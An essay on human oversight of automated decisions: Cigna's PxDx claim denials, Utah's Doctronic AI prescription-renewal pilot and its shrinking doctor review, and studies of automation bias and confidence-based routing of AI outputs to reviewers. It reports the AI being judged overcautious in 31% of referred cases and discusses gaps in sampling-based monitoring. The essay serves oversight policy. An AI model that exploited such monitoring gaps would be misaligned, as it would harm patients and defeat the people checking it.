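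The software, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), was much simpler than a language model. More than a decade earlier, Cigna had drawn up a list of the tests and treatments it would accept for each illness. The software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and company doctors rejected them in batches with an electronic signature. One former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 ..."

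Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that average pace, or about ten years of full-time work at ten minutes per claim.

One of her denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. Cigna rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

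Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was created to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also said these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from receiving care. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures in the company's records were denials.

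Nobody has published the share of these denials that were wrong. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, said it identified claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and he may have been right about many of them. But if a decision depended on something in the patient's file, somebody had to read the file. If the list was enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature added nothing, and Cigna could have said openly that it used the list to decide. Outsiders could then have examined the list and questioned the people who wrote it.

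The incentives also favoured denial. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Suppose it wrongly refused 100 bills of $350 each, and the five patients who appealed all won. Cigna would pay $1,750 that it owed anyway and keep $33,250, less the cost of handling the appeals. In the deterrence formula, this means the chance of being caught was low and the penalty was little more than the debt itself. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

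Two Cigna members sued the insurer in California in 2023, alleging that it had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require, as The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting an AI system or other software deny care on grounds of medical necessity. A doctor or other qualified professional must make that decision, taking the patient's own history and circumstances into account. The law makes it harder to defend signing a denial without opening the file, but it sets no minimum review time, so a regulator would still have to find out whether anyone had read the file.

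### Utah's three phases

Doctronic, an American health company, asked Utah to let its AI system renew prescriptions. The patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in their health. The system then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The pilot began with 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

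Only licensed professionals may normally prescribe, so the state agreed to suspend some of its rules for twelve months. Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, sets out how doctors' involvement would shrink:

| Phase | What doctors review | When |
|---|---|---|
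| 1 | Every renewal for the first 250 patients | Before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients | Afterwards |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month | Afterwards |

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase 2, and the state must approve the move. This is an improvement, because 250 successful renewals of cholesterol tablets are little evidence that the AI can handle blood thinners. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

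Even 250 reviews per group can't rule out rare mistakes. If the system made a dangerous error once in every 1,000 renewals, a batch of 250 would have only a 22% chance of containing one. One of the agreement's benchmarks is how often doctors agree with the AI system, but the agreement doesn't set a minimum rate.

The purpose of review changes between the phases. In phase 1 a doctor can stop a bad renewal. In phase 2 the doctor finds it after the pharmacy has received the order, but may still reach the patient before much harm is done. In phase 3 most patients get no review at all. If the system handled 10,000 renewals a month and made ten dangerous errors, a random 10% sample would contain one of them on average. That may be enough for the state to notice a problem and stop the pilot, but the other nine patients would have to rely on their pharmacist to catch the error, notice it themselves,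 or seek compensation afterwards.

Accounts of phase 2 differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company as planning to sample 10% of cases, while the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The state also told its medical board in April that a clinician would review phase 2 prescriptions soon after they were issued. Unless the state has changed the agreement, a 10% sample would violate it.

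### Objections from the medical board

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only after it took effect. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce argued in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a licensed doctor was reviewing every decision.

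That was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but it didn't justify phase 3, since the pilot was meant to find out whether the state could safely remove that review. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Doctronic had not done so by 5 October, when the state's register still listed the pilot in phase 1, according to *Doctronic + Utah's AI Prescription Pilot (2026)*, a 2026 post by iatroX, which makes reference software for clinicians. The agreement's first term was due to end on 24 October, and the state would decide whether to extend it.

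### What the first five months showed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI system recommended renewing about 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, or about 65 cases per 1,000 requests, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases and often agreed with the AI system. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate. This figure overstates the system's performance, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had approved. A second doctor would probably have objected to some of them.

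Doctors thought the system had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. The state said caution is "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save doctors time, but in the later phases it would also send more borderline cases straight to the pharmacy.

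Fortune (2026) reported in January that Doctronic advertised 99.2% agreement with clinicians. The 91% is more informative. The 99.2% comes from a study of treatment plans in 500 urgent-care video visits. That study did not test prescription renewals, and its authors included Doctronic's founders.

The pilot's results also come from Doctronic's own doctors, and the sample was small. But the reviewers questioned one renewal in eleven, so they were not approving everything they saw. After about three months, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate" at worst. An outside team attacked the system to test it and found possible weaknesses, but the state thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The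 state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and it has since begun an independent review.

### Who pays for a bad renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even if that doctor never saw the case. The state's published answers say that the licensing standards for these doctors "are untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the agreement. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not take action for unlawful or unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. A doctor who reviews a renewal and misses an obvious danger probably falls outside the exemption, because being the named prescriber was not their only role.

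The exemption applies to the state's licensing penalties. Patients can still sue, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for monitoring and operating its system. The state says companies in its pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy. Self-insurance would protect patients less if a young company ran out of money, the problem Shavell described with defendants who can't pay.

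Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company would be responsible in the way a prescribing doctor is. Courts haven't decided the question, mainly because no one has brought it to them.

By phase 3, patients would depend on sampling and on Doctronic's liability. Software enforced liability in the laboratory markets, but a patient harmed by a renewal would have to connect the harm with the drug and show that a careful prescriber would not have renewed it. Many would find that difficult, particularly if they were already ill.

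### Does being accountable make people check?

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students performed a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was usually right. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem, and sometimes it recommended an action that the instruments showed to be wrong. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part of it they would have to justify.

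Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Students who had to answer for something else, such as their response time, did not improve in the same way. The second result is a concern in the Cigna case, because a scorecard that counts cleared cases makes doctors answer for their speed.

Students in a laboratory also had time to look at the instruments, and professionals may respond differently. In an earlier study by Mosier and Skitka, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no clear difference. But pilots who already felt personally responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation. Careful pilots may both feel more responsible and check more.

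A signature alone may do very little. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form instead of at the bottom. Their evidence included a field experiment with a car insurer, in which customers who signed first reported driving more miles. Some government agencies adopted the idea, which was attractive because moving a signature line costs nothing.

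In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published six further experiments involving more than 5,700 people, and signing first had no effect. The following year a post on the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data had been fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. The failed replication removes a popular reason to think that reminding people to be honest will make up for weak incentives or a lack of time. It doesn't show that signatures are useless, because everyone in the main comparison had signed somewhere.

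More recent evidence shows that bad AI advice can mislead even trained professionals. In a 2025 experiment by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors were free to ignore the advice and use other sources. The experiment did not vary accountability, so it doesn't show whether a threatened penalty would have helped.

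### Sending only some cases to a person

If reviewers have limited time, it makes sense to send them the cases most likely to be wrong. Doctronic's system does this when it passes complicated cases to a doctor. But an AI system may be confident about its mistakes.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking such a method could save. Four AI models did six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling account balances. Each model worked in three setups. In the first, it only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a source and state its confidence in each answer. In the third, it did all of that and then reviewed its own work.

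The aim was to leave no more than 1% of all answers wrong after human review. For each setup that stated its confidence, Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence level below which every answer would go to review, then tested that cut-off on the other half.

| Setup | Answers sent to a person | Times the 1% limit held |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task only | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Cites sources and states confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
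| Also reviews its own work | 44% | 16 of 20 |

Halving the work is valuable, but the 100% figure makes the saving in the table look larger than it is. The plain setup got 96.2% of its answers right, so a firm that knew this could check a random 74% of them and expect about 1% of all answers to remain wrong. Using confidence to choose which answers to check still does better than choosing at random.

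Ahuja describes the self-reviewing setup as the only one that failed to keep errors within the limit. By the counts, however, both selective setups sometimes failed, and they differed by a single case. A better argument against self-review is that it took 2.3 times as long as the plain setup with no detectable gain in accuracy. In hindsight, a person would have needed to review 47% of the self-reviewing setup's answers, rather than 44%, to keep errors within the limit.

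The models' confidence was only a weak guide to whether an answer was right. In the setup where models stated their confidence, they rated a right answer above a wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For summaries of long documents, the figure across setups was 52%. No human reviewers took part, so the calculation assumes that people catch every error that reaches them. Tired reviewers would miss some, leaving more than 1% of answers wrong.

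For prescriptions, these results are a reason to keep having doctors review a random sample of renewals as well as the cases the AI system refers to them. If the system misses a dangerous drug interaction, it will approve the renewal with confidence, and a doctor who sees only the doubtful cases won't see that one. Random sampling gives every approved renewal some chance of review. The sampling rate could also be higher for drugs where a mistake would do more harm, rather than a flat 5–10% for all drugs.

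### Whether a person has to answer

In *Position*, Liu and colleagues argue that even if an AI system could verify its own work perfectly, high-stakes decisions would still need someone who understands the content and accepts responsibility for its use. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group, made a similar argument about Utah. It objects that clinicians remain liable while AI companies try to avoid the same liability. It wants a doctor to be clearly accountable whenever AI does something that counts as practising medicine.

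The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how this can go wrong in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had to take over, and much of the blame fell on them.

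Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* explains how ordinary growth can put a reviewer in this position, which is much like that of the engineer who had to approve 40 code changes a day. The essay uses PxDx as an example and defines accountability lag as the widening gap between how fast AI systems can act and how fast institutions can govern what they do. It suggests asking who would review the extra decisions, and who could stop the system, if its use grew a hundredfold.

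If Utah's renewals grew from 100 a month to 10,000 and each review took five minutes, reviewing all of them would take 833 hours a month instead of eight. A 10% sample would take 83 hours, which one part-time doctor could manage. At a million renewals a month, a 10% sample would need about 50 full-time doctors, and the company would be under pressure to shrink the sample or rush the reviews.

Liu and colleagues have a good answer to the PxDx example. Their rule requires a signer who understands the content, and nobody can understand a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna broke the rule and the example doesn't refute it. They also say people need not review everything. Low-stakes material could carry an "unvalidated" label, and one expert's validation could serve the next 99 users. Reusing a validation would work for a rule about which two drugs are dangerous together. It would work less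 well for a patient who mentions a new cough, because reviewing earlier patients' cases doesn't establish what the cough means for this one.

Elish's side can reply that requiring signers to understand what they sign doesn't give them the time to do it. A company that profits from volume has a reason to let them sign without reading, as long as they take the blame. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to make whoever sets the number of cases and the time for each liable. Utah's agreement partly does this by sparing the doctor who only lends a name and leaving the company open to claims.

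If AI systems checked their own work perfectly, the doctor signing off would have no errors to find. Patients might still want someone to explain the decision, hear an objection and pay for any harm, but a company with staff and money could do all three. The case for an individual doctor is stronger while AI systems still make mistakes, because a doctor who can refuse a renewal protects the patient before anything goes wrong. In Utah's first phase, doctors can refuse renewals, and they did so, at least provisionally, for 9% of those the system recommended.

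Utah can end Doctronic's permission at any time and for any reason, although the company has no medical licence to lose. Losing that permission could hurt a company that wants to sell automated renewals in other states more than a lawsuit would. But the state needs good information to use this power well, and so far most of its information has come from Doctronic. That makes the independent review more important than another month of the company's own agreement rates.
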